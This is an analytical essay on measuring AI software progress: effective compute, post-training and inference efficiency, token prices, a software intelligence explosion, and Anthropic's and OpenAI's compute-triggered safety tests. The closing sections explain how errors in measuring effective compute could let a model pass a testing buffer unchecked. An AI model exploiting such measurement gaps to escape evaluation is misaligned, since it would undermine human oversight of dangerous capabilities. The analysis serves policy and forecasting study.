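Experiments are harder to assign. A developer finds a better recipe by making many smaller runs. Suppose an earlier company used 10^25 FLOP on experiments and 10^25 FLOP on its final run. A later company matches that model using 9 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments and 10^24 FLOP on its final run. The software gain is a factor of 10 if only the final runs are counted, but a factor of 2 if experiments are included.

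Effective compute normally compares final training runs, which makes sense if others can reuse the recipe without repeating the research. But it is a poor measure of how much compute a company uses to make that progress. According to 机器之心's summary of his December 2026 article, Kaplan argues that compute is perhaps still the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it, even though the compute used in a single run no longer indicates how capable a model is.

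### Improving a finished model

Before reasoning models appeared, forecasters mostly studied the first stage of training. Davidson and colleagues studied how much developers could improve a model after that stage. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the model's score by the same amount.

The estimates come from published results in which a small improved model beat a larger plain one, not from new experiments. Each such result gives a lower bound on the gain from the improvement. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests is more than 20.

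| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
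| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

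Most of the post-training improvements had a gain above 5 and used less than 1% of the original training compute. But several of them need much more inference compute for every question, which the user pays for. The 2.5% figure for learning from a larger model again leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

InstructGPT's gain over plain text-prediction models varies so much by task that an average would misrepresent it. These models follow instructions badly at almost any size, so training InstructGPT to follow them produced an enormous gain on that task. The training produced no gain on many other language tests.

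Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any one figure but more in the general picture. They could not say how the gains combine or change with scale. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, lists problems with the measure itself and reliance on an ill-defined "average task" among its limitations. It concludes that better forecasts need experiments.

These figures describe models from the early 2020s. Developers have since built many of the same ideas into the models they release, so current benchmark scores already reflect them. Comparing a new model's score with an old one's and then multiplying by a separate gain for step-by-step reasoning counts that gain twice. Epoch AI puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10-fold on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

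### Compute spent on reinforcement learning

Analysts could safely ignore post-training when it took 0.31% of a model's training compute. They no longer can, but Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. The best-known estimate of yearly progress in post-training, 3-fold, comes from Anthropic's safety policy, which calls it informal and gives no reasoning.

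The omission raises the measured gain. Suppose an old model used 10^25 FLOP, with no reinforcement learning, and a new model matches it with 10^24 FLOP for text prediction and another 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The true catch-up gain is 5. An analyst who knows only about the text-prediction compute will report a gain of 10, because the benchmark score includes the effect of reinforcement learning but the compute figure excludes the FLOP used for it.

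Anthropic's Kaplan said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes post-training, as backslashN notes, so reinforcement learning used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of these models. Anthropic has not published the split, so how much less is unknown. 机器之心 reports that the company runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises), which suggests a large effort but doesn't show how much compute it used.

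### Operations or chip-hours?

A count of FLOP treats every operation as equal and ignores how long it takes. Developers pay for chips by the hour, and the hours that a run needs depend on two more things:

chip-hours = C / (3,600 × peak speed × utilisation)

C is the training compute in FLOP, and the peak speed is the number of operations per second the chip could do if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of this speed that the run achieves. It falls when chips wait for data from memory or from each other. The peak speed depends on the number format. A chip usually does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, because each number takes half the space.

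Take a run of 10^25 FLOP on a chip that can do 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers.

| Number format | Utilisation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 40% | 6.9 million |
| 8-bit | 40% | 3.5 million |
| 8-bit | 60% | 2.3 million |

If chip time falls to a third while the FLOP count stays the same, and the model is equally good, efficiency has tripled when measured in chip-hours but has not changed when measured in FLOP. A network design that halves the number of operations but also halves utilisation is a twofold gain in FLOP and saves no chip time.

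Some of the missed gains are large. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that FlashAttention alone made some training setups three times as fast. The post's guess is that, on fixed hardware, such optimisations could make a hasty first version about 20 times as fast. It also argues that these gains must run out, because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot take up less than one bit.

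Counting chip-hours works well for a company that wants to know what its engineers have saved, provided that it compares runs on the same type of chip. Otherwise the gain includes hardware progress. An analyst also has to avoid mixing chip-hours with FLOP. If engineers raise utilisation from 40% to 60%, the same chips do 1.5 times as many operations in the same time, and the FLOP count already includes that gain. Multiplying by another 1.5 for better software would count the gain twice, giving 2.25 instead of 1.5.

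Gains from number formats are the hardest to classify as hardware or software, because 8-bit training needs both a chip that supports it and a training method that keeps the model accurate. Either choice is defensible as long as the gain is counted only once.

### When outsiders overestimate the compute

Kaplan's statement also implies that many public compute figures are wrong. Faisal reports that most Claude models of 2026 took far less compute than outsiders had estimated.

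In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, an outside observer, corrected his estimate of the compute used to train Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had guessed that they started with a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using 8-bit numbers and the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. He now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit numbers and the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. Half as many chips, each doing half as many operations per second, would do a quarter of the FLOP in the same time.

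His revised guesses about the models themselves give the same answer. For a model with N active parameters (those it uses for each token) and r training tokens per active parameter, the 6ND rule becomes:

C ≈ 6 × r × N²

| | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| New guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

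Compute depends on the square of N, the model's size, so a moderate error in size becomes a larger error in compute. Nesov had estimated the size partly from Anthropic's prices, by calculating how large a model could be and still earn a plausible profit. That calculation depends on how fully Anthropic uses its chips when serving customers, which he now thinks he overestimated. The new figures are also guesses, and he adjusted them after seeing Anthropic's statement, so their agreement with it doesn't confirm them.

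The later model's compute is in the denominator of the measured gain, so overestimating it makes the gain too small. Suppose the old software would have needed 10^27 FLOP to match the later model. The counterfactual gain is then 3.3 with the old guess of the later model's compute and 13.7 with the new one. The model's effective compute is 10^27 FLOP in both cases, so the error only changes how much of it the analyst credits to software. The old guess makes the yearly rate too low by a factor of 4.2 if the comparison spans one year, and by a factor of 1.6 if it spans three.

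Statistical estimates can go wrong in the same way if outsiders overestimate compute more for later models. With the average slope from Meta's LLaMA families, the rise in frontier capability between 2023 and 2025 implies that effective compute grew 26-fold a year. If actual compute grew 5-fold a year, software contributed about 5-fold. If outsiders overestimated the compute of recent models and it really grew only 3-fold, software contributed nearly 9-fold. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not affect the result, because the estimated growth would be the same.

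Scher's method already favours models whose compute outsiders have underestimated. If an overestimate makes a model's compute look too high, the method leaves it off the line of models that use the least compute for their capability, so an efficient Claude model could be missing.

Kaplan's statement does not justify raising every published rate, because it covers most Claude models of one year and no models from other companies. Its limit also applies to a single training run, which may leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If a model took 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its teacher took 3 × 10^26, counting both would lower the gain in the example from 13.7 to 2.7, below the 3.3 from the mistaken guess.

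## Can the same comparison be made for inference compute?

A model also uses compute every time someone runs it. Both retrospective questions apply to this inference compute, measured per task instead of per training run. The catch-up question is how little compute a later model needs to do a task as reliably as an earlier one did. The counterfactual question is how much compute the earlier model would need to match the later one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats inference compute as the kind that matters for automating AI research, because a company with a fixed stock of chips can run more automated researchers if each one needs less compute.

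A network does about two operations per active parameter for each token it processes, so:

inference compute per task ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

An older model with 200 billion active parameters that solves a problem in 1,000 tokens uses 4 × 10^14 FLOP. A newer model with 20 billion active parameters that reasons for 10,000 tokens uses the same amount. If both succeed equally often, the newer model needs a tenth as much compute per token but no less per task. These figures leave out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so the newer model may use more compute overall.

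The comparison also needs a fixed success rate. If someone can recognise a wrong answer and let the model try again, the expected compute per correct answer is the compute per attempt divided by the success rate. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per attempt, a model that succeeds 50% of the time needs 8 × 10^14 FLOP per correct answer on average, and one that succeeds 80% of the time needs 5 × 10^14.

Some tasks leave little room for saving tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model could in principle answer a mathematics problem with a single token, but cannot finish a software project in fewer tokens than a concise version of the code contains.

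### Fewer parameters for the same score

The best-known estimate of progress on the inference side is based on parameter counts. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective parameter count divided by its actual parameter count. The effective count is the number of parameters a model trained with a fixed reference recipe would need to get the same benchmark score.

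To find it, they trained small reference models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss on benchmark answers from its size and amount of training text. Models this small score no better than chance on most benchmarks, so they used stronger public models to fit a second formula that predicts score from loss. They could then work backwards from any model's score to the number of parameters a reference model would need to match it, assuming the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

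Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models and five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and code. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a 12-fold increase a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with 35% of the parameters. They conclude that the cost of inference at a given level of performance is also falling exponentially. This assumes that the number of tokens per answer stays the same, which was reasonable for the base models they tested but not for models that reason at length.

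The method also relies on a long extrapolation. An effective size of 80 billion parameters is 100 times the size of the largest reference model. Because the reference model's training text is fixed at 1 trillion tokens, adding parameters can't reduce its loss below a certain level. A model whose loss is below that level has no finite effective size.

A 2026 test found almost no such progress in factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asked models up to 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the founding years of institutions. A model can't work these out by reasoning, so it has to store them, and storage takes parameters. If density for this ability had grown at the published rate, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, it rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04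 to 0.33.

Li calls this a falsification of the densing law for factual knowledge. It rules out anything close to the published rate, but the upper end of the interval is still around 1.8-fold a year, about a quarter of the published rate on a logarithmic scale. The result also concerns parameters, not operations. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did. If factual knowledge depends on the total, a model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, could store about as much factual knowledge as an ordinary network of 1 trillion, with a twentieth of the operations per token.

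### Falling prices

Companies rarely publish how many active parameters their models have, but they publish prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gives the price of running the whole benchmark, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes much more text. They used regression to estimate how fast that price fell at a given score.

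Their main results cover only models on the frontier of price and performance, leaving out any model that cost more and performed worse than an earlier one. The table gives the yearly fall in price, with 90% intervals.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
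| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | Too few models | Too few models |

The last column is their estimate of software progress in inference, about 3-fold a year. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to its cost. The researchers removed the effect of hardware by assuming that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. But the trend they cite is a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which is only a 23% fall in cost. Using 23% would raise the estimates to about 3.5-fold a year.

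The choice of models matters much more than that correction. When every open-weight model is included, not just those on the frontier, the hardware-adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.85, meaning no detectable progress. Gundlach and colleagues think the difference arises because many developers aim for speed or for abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. That explanation is reasonable, but models can also reach the frontier because they happen to be underpriced or well tuned to the test.

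The estimated rate also depends on which variable the regression predicts. The main estimates predict price from score and date, which gives a 5-fold fall in price a year on GPQA Diamond. The researchers also predicted score from price and date, and those coefficients imply a fall of about 16-fold a year. This figure assumes that the second regression uses base-10 logarithms, as the two sets of results together suggest. Random variation in scores biases the first estimate downward, and random variation in prices biases the second upward, so the true rate is probably between them.

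#### Epoch AI's range

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of token prices found much faster declines. Gundlach and colleagues put them at 10- to 1,000-fold a year at fixed performance and suggest three reasons for the gap. Epoch AI compared prices per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. Its data also start earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and include far fewer models for each benchmark, so each model could affect the slope more.

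In both analyses, prices fell faster at higher levels of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. The higher bands cover newer capabilities, so this may be the same pattern as in training, where the easiest savings come soon after a capability first appears.

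#### Why a price is not a count of operations

A price includes the seller's profit, so a company can halve its price when a rival appears without changing its model. On the mathematics benchmark, prices fell 2.5 times as fast per year across all models as among open-weight models, and the researchers attribute gaps of this kind to competition. Prices can also stay the same while costs fall. The researchers found only one case of a company changing the token price of an existing proprietary model.

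Batching, which means serving many users at once, can change the cost even more. To produce one token, a chip has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory, but it can use each reading for many users. Suppose a chip that costs $3.60 an hour can read these parameters 100 times a second. With one user, it produces 100 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost $10. With 100 users, each still gets nearly 100 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost about 10 cents. The number of operations per token is the same in both cases.

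Faster service usually means smaller batches or more chips per user, so the same model can have several prices. Gundlach agreed with a commenter that many providers set their prices for low-latency service, and hopes that using the cheapest provider of each model reduces the problem. Estimating a model's size from its price has the same weakness. Li puts the uncertainty at a factor of two or more because outsiders don't know the batching, hardware or number format.

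#### Counting operations or energy

Open models allow a more direct measurement, but published measurements don't yet give a usable rate. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the FLOP per question and reports steadily improving efficiency. Its efficiency score is average accuracy divided by the base-10 logarithm of FLOP, so the score hardly depends on compute. A model with 60% accuracy at 10^14 FLOP scores 4.3, and one with 66% at 10^15 FLOP scores 4.4. The second counts as more efficient although it uses ten times the compute for six more percentage points.

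*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found no detectable trend in energy per benchmark point by release date on any of three hardware platforms. This is compatible with the falling prices, because energy per point doesn't measure the energy needed to reach a fixed score. Dividing energy by score would be a fair comparison only if a score of 80 took twice as much energy as a score of 40, and it normally takes far more. Newer models could therefore reach old scores with much less energy and still show no improvement on this measure. The study did find progress among models that don't reason before answering, where successors of the same size scored 7.6 points higher for about the same energy.

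*The Price of Progress* cites another energy study that found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 on fixed hardware, and calls it similar to its own result of about 3-fold a year. But a 3.1-fold gain over two years is only about 1.8-fold a year.

### Giving the older model more tokens

The counterfactual question is easier to test for inference than for training, because nobody has to train a new model. An analyst can let the old model reason for longer or make more attempts, and see whether it matches the newer model's performance.

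With independent attempts and a reliable way to check answers, a model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 90% chance of solving it at least once in 230 attempts. If a later model has a 90% chance on its first attempt, and each attempt uses the same amount of compute, the counterfactual gain is 230. But if the older model has no chance on 30% of the tasks in a benchmark, its score levels off at 70% however many attempts it gets, and the gain from a later model that scores 80% is infinite. Without a way to check answers, the older model may level off much sooner, because taking the most common of 1,000 answers doesn't help if that answer is wrong.

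The older model's curve also depends on how it uses the extra compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that the relation between accuracy and inference compute takes different forms for different techniques, so there isn't a single curve to extend.

#### Measured curves

The most careful measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models far more tokens than usual. The models spanned three generations, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right. The gains below are averages over the six models.

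| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

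On HealthBench, using more than 600 times as many tokens barely improved scores, so an older model that starts out behind will stay behind. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are less informative because the usual budgets were already large and the researchers less than doubled them.

FrontierMath shows the clearest difference between generations. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later ones mostly kept improving up to larger budgets. However, the sample had only 12 problems, so each is worth more than 8 percentage points. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within its budget of 100 million tokens, apparently because it couldn't do the remaining steps. The later Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score. No number of extra tokens seems enough for Sonnet 4.5 to match it, at least with the simple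 methods in this test. Better tools or a different way of splitting up the attempts might have improved the older model's score.

McFadyen and colleagues also separated three ways a newer model can be better. It can solve tasks that older models never solved, solve the same tasks more reliably, or use fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on five. They used significantly fewer tokens on four, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at tasks that every model could solve. Without this restriction, the extra tokens that harder tasks take could hide a saving.

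These curves show token use, and the models' active parameter counts are secret. If a newer model uses half as many tokens but has twice as many active parameters, it saves no compute. The scoring is also lenient, because a run counts as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

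#### Later models also spend more

A later model's higher score may partly reflect a larger inference budget. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of getting the best available score on its three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even though the cost of any fixed score was falling. On GPQA Diamond, progress at a fixed cost was only about half as fast as progress overall. The gap was smaller for mathematics and software engineering. A counterfactual comparison has to divide by the larger amount of inference compute that the later model used, so a big jump in scores can correspond to a modest gain in efficiency.

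### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can lower inference compute without any new software by training a smaller network on more text. The table uses the 2022 loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to show what a smaller network needs to reach the same loss as a network with the best split between parameters and text.

| Size of network, and compute per token | Training text | Training compute |
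|---|---|---|
| Best split | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| A quarter | 12 times | 2.9 times |
| An eighth | 810 times | 100 times |

Halving the model's size once takes little extra training compute, but halving it a third time takes an impractical amount. Below about a tenth of the original size, no amount of training text is enough to match the original model's capability. An analyst who looks only at inference could see the quarter-size model as a fourfold gain in efficiency, even though its developer used the same software and nearly three times as much training compute.

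This affects the densing law, which compares every model with a reference trained on 1 trillion tokens. A developer can raise the density of a small network without any new ideas by training it on 10 trillion tokens instead. Some of the 12-fold yearly growth in density probably comes from this, because developers have been training small models on more and more text.

If developers kept to the best split instead, a reduction in training compute would bring a smaller reduction in inference compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is about 120N² and inference compute per token is 2N, so inference compute per token grows with the square root of training compute. Software that cuts the training compute for a given capability tenfold would then cut inference compute per token by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year for training therefore fits the estimate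 of about 3-fold a year from open-weight prices. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the calculation ignores changes in how much text a model writes per answer.

Conversely, a model with less training can make up for it by reasoning longer. Which option is more efficient depends on how much people use the model. Suppose two models succeed equally often. The first took 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 4 × 10^14 per task, and the second took 3 × 10^24 and uses 10^14 per task. The first uses less total compute, including training, until each model has done about 7 billion tasks. After 100 billion tasks, the second has used about a third as much as the first.

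A report of an inference gain therefore needs to state what happened to training compute, and a report of a training gain needs to state how many tokens each model could use. The number of tokens would matter even more if METR's December 2026 hypothesis about OpenAI's loss record is right, and models differ in how much they gain from additional output tokens.

Suppose two models have the same size and loss, and both score 50 with 1,000 tokens. The first gains 2 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and the second gains 10. To reach 54, the first needs 100,000 tokens and the second needs about 2,500. The second model's efficiency gain over the first is therefore 1 at a score of 50 and about 40 at a score of 54, but comparing their losses would show no difference.

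The curves that McFadyen and colleagues measured fit this idea, since newer models' scores rose faster with additional tokens on every benchmark except HealthBench. But better base models could produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to measure both loss and token curves for the same models, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could do that, each for its own models.

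## What happens when the estimates are put into forecasts and safety thresholds?

Forecasters use estimates of software progress to judge whether AI could rapidly improve itself, and AI companies and governments have written rules that apply to models above a certain amount of compute. The forecasts and the rules both depend heavily on the yearly rate of software progress, and Ho's 80% interval for that rate runs from 2-fold to 50-fold.

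### Could AI research speed itself up?

Suppose AI systems can do all the work of AI research, and nobody adds any chips. Better software then lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which improve the software further. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with a toy model. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one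 before. Efficiency would then become infinite after eight months, although physical limits would slow progress before that. The threshold between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling takes twice as much research as the last.

The parameter r captures this in one number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If research inputs have been growing at a steady rate, r is a simple ratio:

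r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

r = ln(yearly software gain) / ln(yearly growth factor of inputs)

If inputs grow fourfold a year, a 3-fold yearly gain in software efficiency gives r = ln(3)/ln(4) = 0.79, and a 10-fold gain gives r = 1.66. With fixed chips, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Software gain per year | r, if inputs grow fourfold a year | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before |
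|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.50 | 2.0 times |
| 3-fold | 0.79 | 1.2 times |
| 4-fold | 1.00 | The same |
| 10-fold | 1.66 | 0.76 times |
| 50-fold | 2.82 | 0.64 times |

Ho's interval therefore includes both a rapid slowdown and an explosion. If the first doubling takes a month, efficiency becomes infinite in a little over four months with r = 1.66. With r = 0.79, efficiency still doubles six times in the first year, a 64-fold gain, so progress can be fast at first even when r is below 1.

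The value of r depends as much on the growth of research inputs as on the software gain. If inputs only doubled each year, even a 3-fold gain would give r = 1.58. Inputs are hard to measure, and researchers often count only the people working in a field. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate of this kind for image recognition, with a central value of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Forethought concludes that r is probably above 1 for AI software, but these fields are weak evidence about language models.

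Another problem is that most estimates measure training efficiency, while the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. If developers keep to the best split between parameters and training text, a 10-fold gain in training efficiency reduces inference compute per token by only about 3.2-fold. With inputs growing fourfold, that gives r = 0.83 instead of 1.66. Forethought answers that a company can also use training gains to build more capable researchers, which counts towards r as well. That is reasonable, but it requires estimating how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth, which effective compute doesn't measure.

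### Do larger training runs inflate r?

Past software gains came while training runs were growing quickly. The part of those gains that depended on larger runs would not recur in an explosion with a fixed number of chips, so estimates of r that include it are too high.

The effect could be large. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues gives a yearly gain of 3.5-fold along the historical path of compute and 1.9-fold at constant compute. If inputs grow fourfold a year, r is 0.90 along the historical path and 0.45 at constant compute.

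The constant-compute gain is the relevant measure for r because a company in this scenario has new software but the same chips. The catch-up gain applies to a training run smaller than the company could do, and the counterfactual gain applies to one larger than it could do. In the earlier example of two crossing scaling curves five years apart, the forecast depends on which gain is used to calculate r. The table assumes that research inputs doubled every year.

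| Measure | Gain over five years | r |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up gain | 10-fold | 0.66 |
| Constant-compute gain | 16-fold | 0.80 |
| Counterfactual gain | 100-fold | 1.33 |

Davidson accepts the argument but expects the bias to be small in AI companies' own estimates, because he guesses that they measure their progress every few months. Each measurement compares new software with only slightly older software, so the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM no longer counts as new progress. With his invented figures and inputs growing fourfold a year, measuring once a year adds about 0.21 to r, while measuring every quarter adds about 0.05. Subtracting this bias would bring an estimate of 1.1 below 1 if the measurements were yearly, but not if they were quarterly.

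This reply works for a company's internal figures, if Davidson is right about how companies produce them. It doesn't work for public estimates that compare software many years apart, and it doesn't address how compute affects discovery. Josephson argues that a shortage of compute could hold back an explosion if the benefits of the most important advances appear only when a lot of compute is used. Automated researchers might then have excellent ideas but too little compute to test them at the necessary scale.

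However, better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can support larger tests over time. Forethought also suggests, in its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, that each level of compute may make new innovations possible. Past gains at 10^18 FLOP would then be weak evidence of how much researchers could find at 10^27 or 10^32. On this view, scale dependence makes r more uncertain and could either raise or lower the chance of an explosion.

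Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that earlier studies mostly ignored both scale dependence and improvements in data quality, and that some analyses of an intelligence explosion used estimates that were too conservative. These errors partly offset each other, but nobody knows by how much.

The data that Davidson wants AI companies to publish would show how large the bias is. They would have to include the old scaling curve, the new flagship model's performance, and the performance of the new software when trained with only the old amount of compute. To calculate r, outsiders would also need to know how fast the company's research staff and experiment compute had grown. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, also argues for releasing this information.

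### Forecasting when a capability will arrive

Some forecasters express a future milestone as an amount of effective compute and then estimate when developers will reach it. The AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), does this for an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The model originally used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute required. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, partly because nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to the milestone.

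An error in the estimated rate of software progress cancels out if compute and software keep growing as before. A forecaster who overestimates the rate will overestimate future growth in effective compute, but will also overestimate how much effective compute past improvements took, and so set the requirement for the milestone too high.

They no longer cancel if the growth of compute changes. Suppose a milestone is two years away on the current trend, with training compute growing fivefold a year, and then training compute stops growing. If software improves threefold a year, the milestone is 4.9 years away. If it improves tenfold, the milestone is 3.4 years away. Both figures assume that software keeps improving at the same pace without more compute, which the argument about scale-dependent innovations gives reason to doubt.

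### Safety tests triggered by effective compute

AI companies have also used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Anthropic combined the fourfold step with a safety buffer. It aimed to design its tests so that a model would fail them while its effective compute was still a factor of 6 below the level of real concern. A model just short of the warning level at one test could have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, so it would still be inside the buffer.

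That leaves a margin for error of a factor of only 1.5, the ratio of 6 to 4. Suppose the company calculates effective compute from loss and assumes a scaling exponent γ of 0.20 when the true value is 0.15. An increase that it records as fourfold is then 6.3-fold, and the model could pass through the whole buffer between two tests.

The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have taken to train without improvements in training techniques. This is the counterfactual question, which suits a test of new frontier models because they go beyond anything the old software has produced. The company also only has to extrapolate the old curve by a factor of four, which is a short distance. The policy said little about how to measure effective compute beyond giving the example of tracking loss on a test set.

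#### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In June 2024, Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than its earlier Opus model but had not reached the fourfold threshold. Outsiders couldn't check the claim or be sure what the company had calculated.

For example, suppose an older model is trained with 10^25 FLOP, using the split between parameters and training text that gives the lowest loss. A newer one is trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the company wants it to be cheap to run, so it uses a much smaller network and 100 times the best ratio of text to parameters. Under the 2022 loss formula, the two models have about the same loss. If the company calculates effective compute from performance, the two are therefore about equal. But if it multiplies actual compute by the efficiency gain of the new architecture and training method, which is 1 here, effective compute has grown fivefold and the tests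 are due.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) defined effective compute by performance. A K-fold increase now meant an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from training the baseline model with K times as much compute. Anthropic planned to track this during the text-prediction stage of training with a weighted mix of datasets on subjects such as coding and science. It gave no weights or scaling curves, called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

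The 2024 version kept the fourfold step but changed the calendar rule to require a full assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of these improvements.

The calendar rule mattered because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite being much more capable. A trigger based only on loss would have missed that increase in capability. A limit on loss, as OpenAI has proposed, would miss such increases too.

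#### OpenAI's twofold step and later policies

OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set a shorter interval, with tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Anthropic's 2023 policy also suggested that more dangerous models might need tests at every twofold increase. How often such rules require tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows 15-fold a year, it doubles about every three months and quadruples about every six. At 50-fold a year, the intervals are about two and four months.

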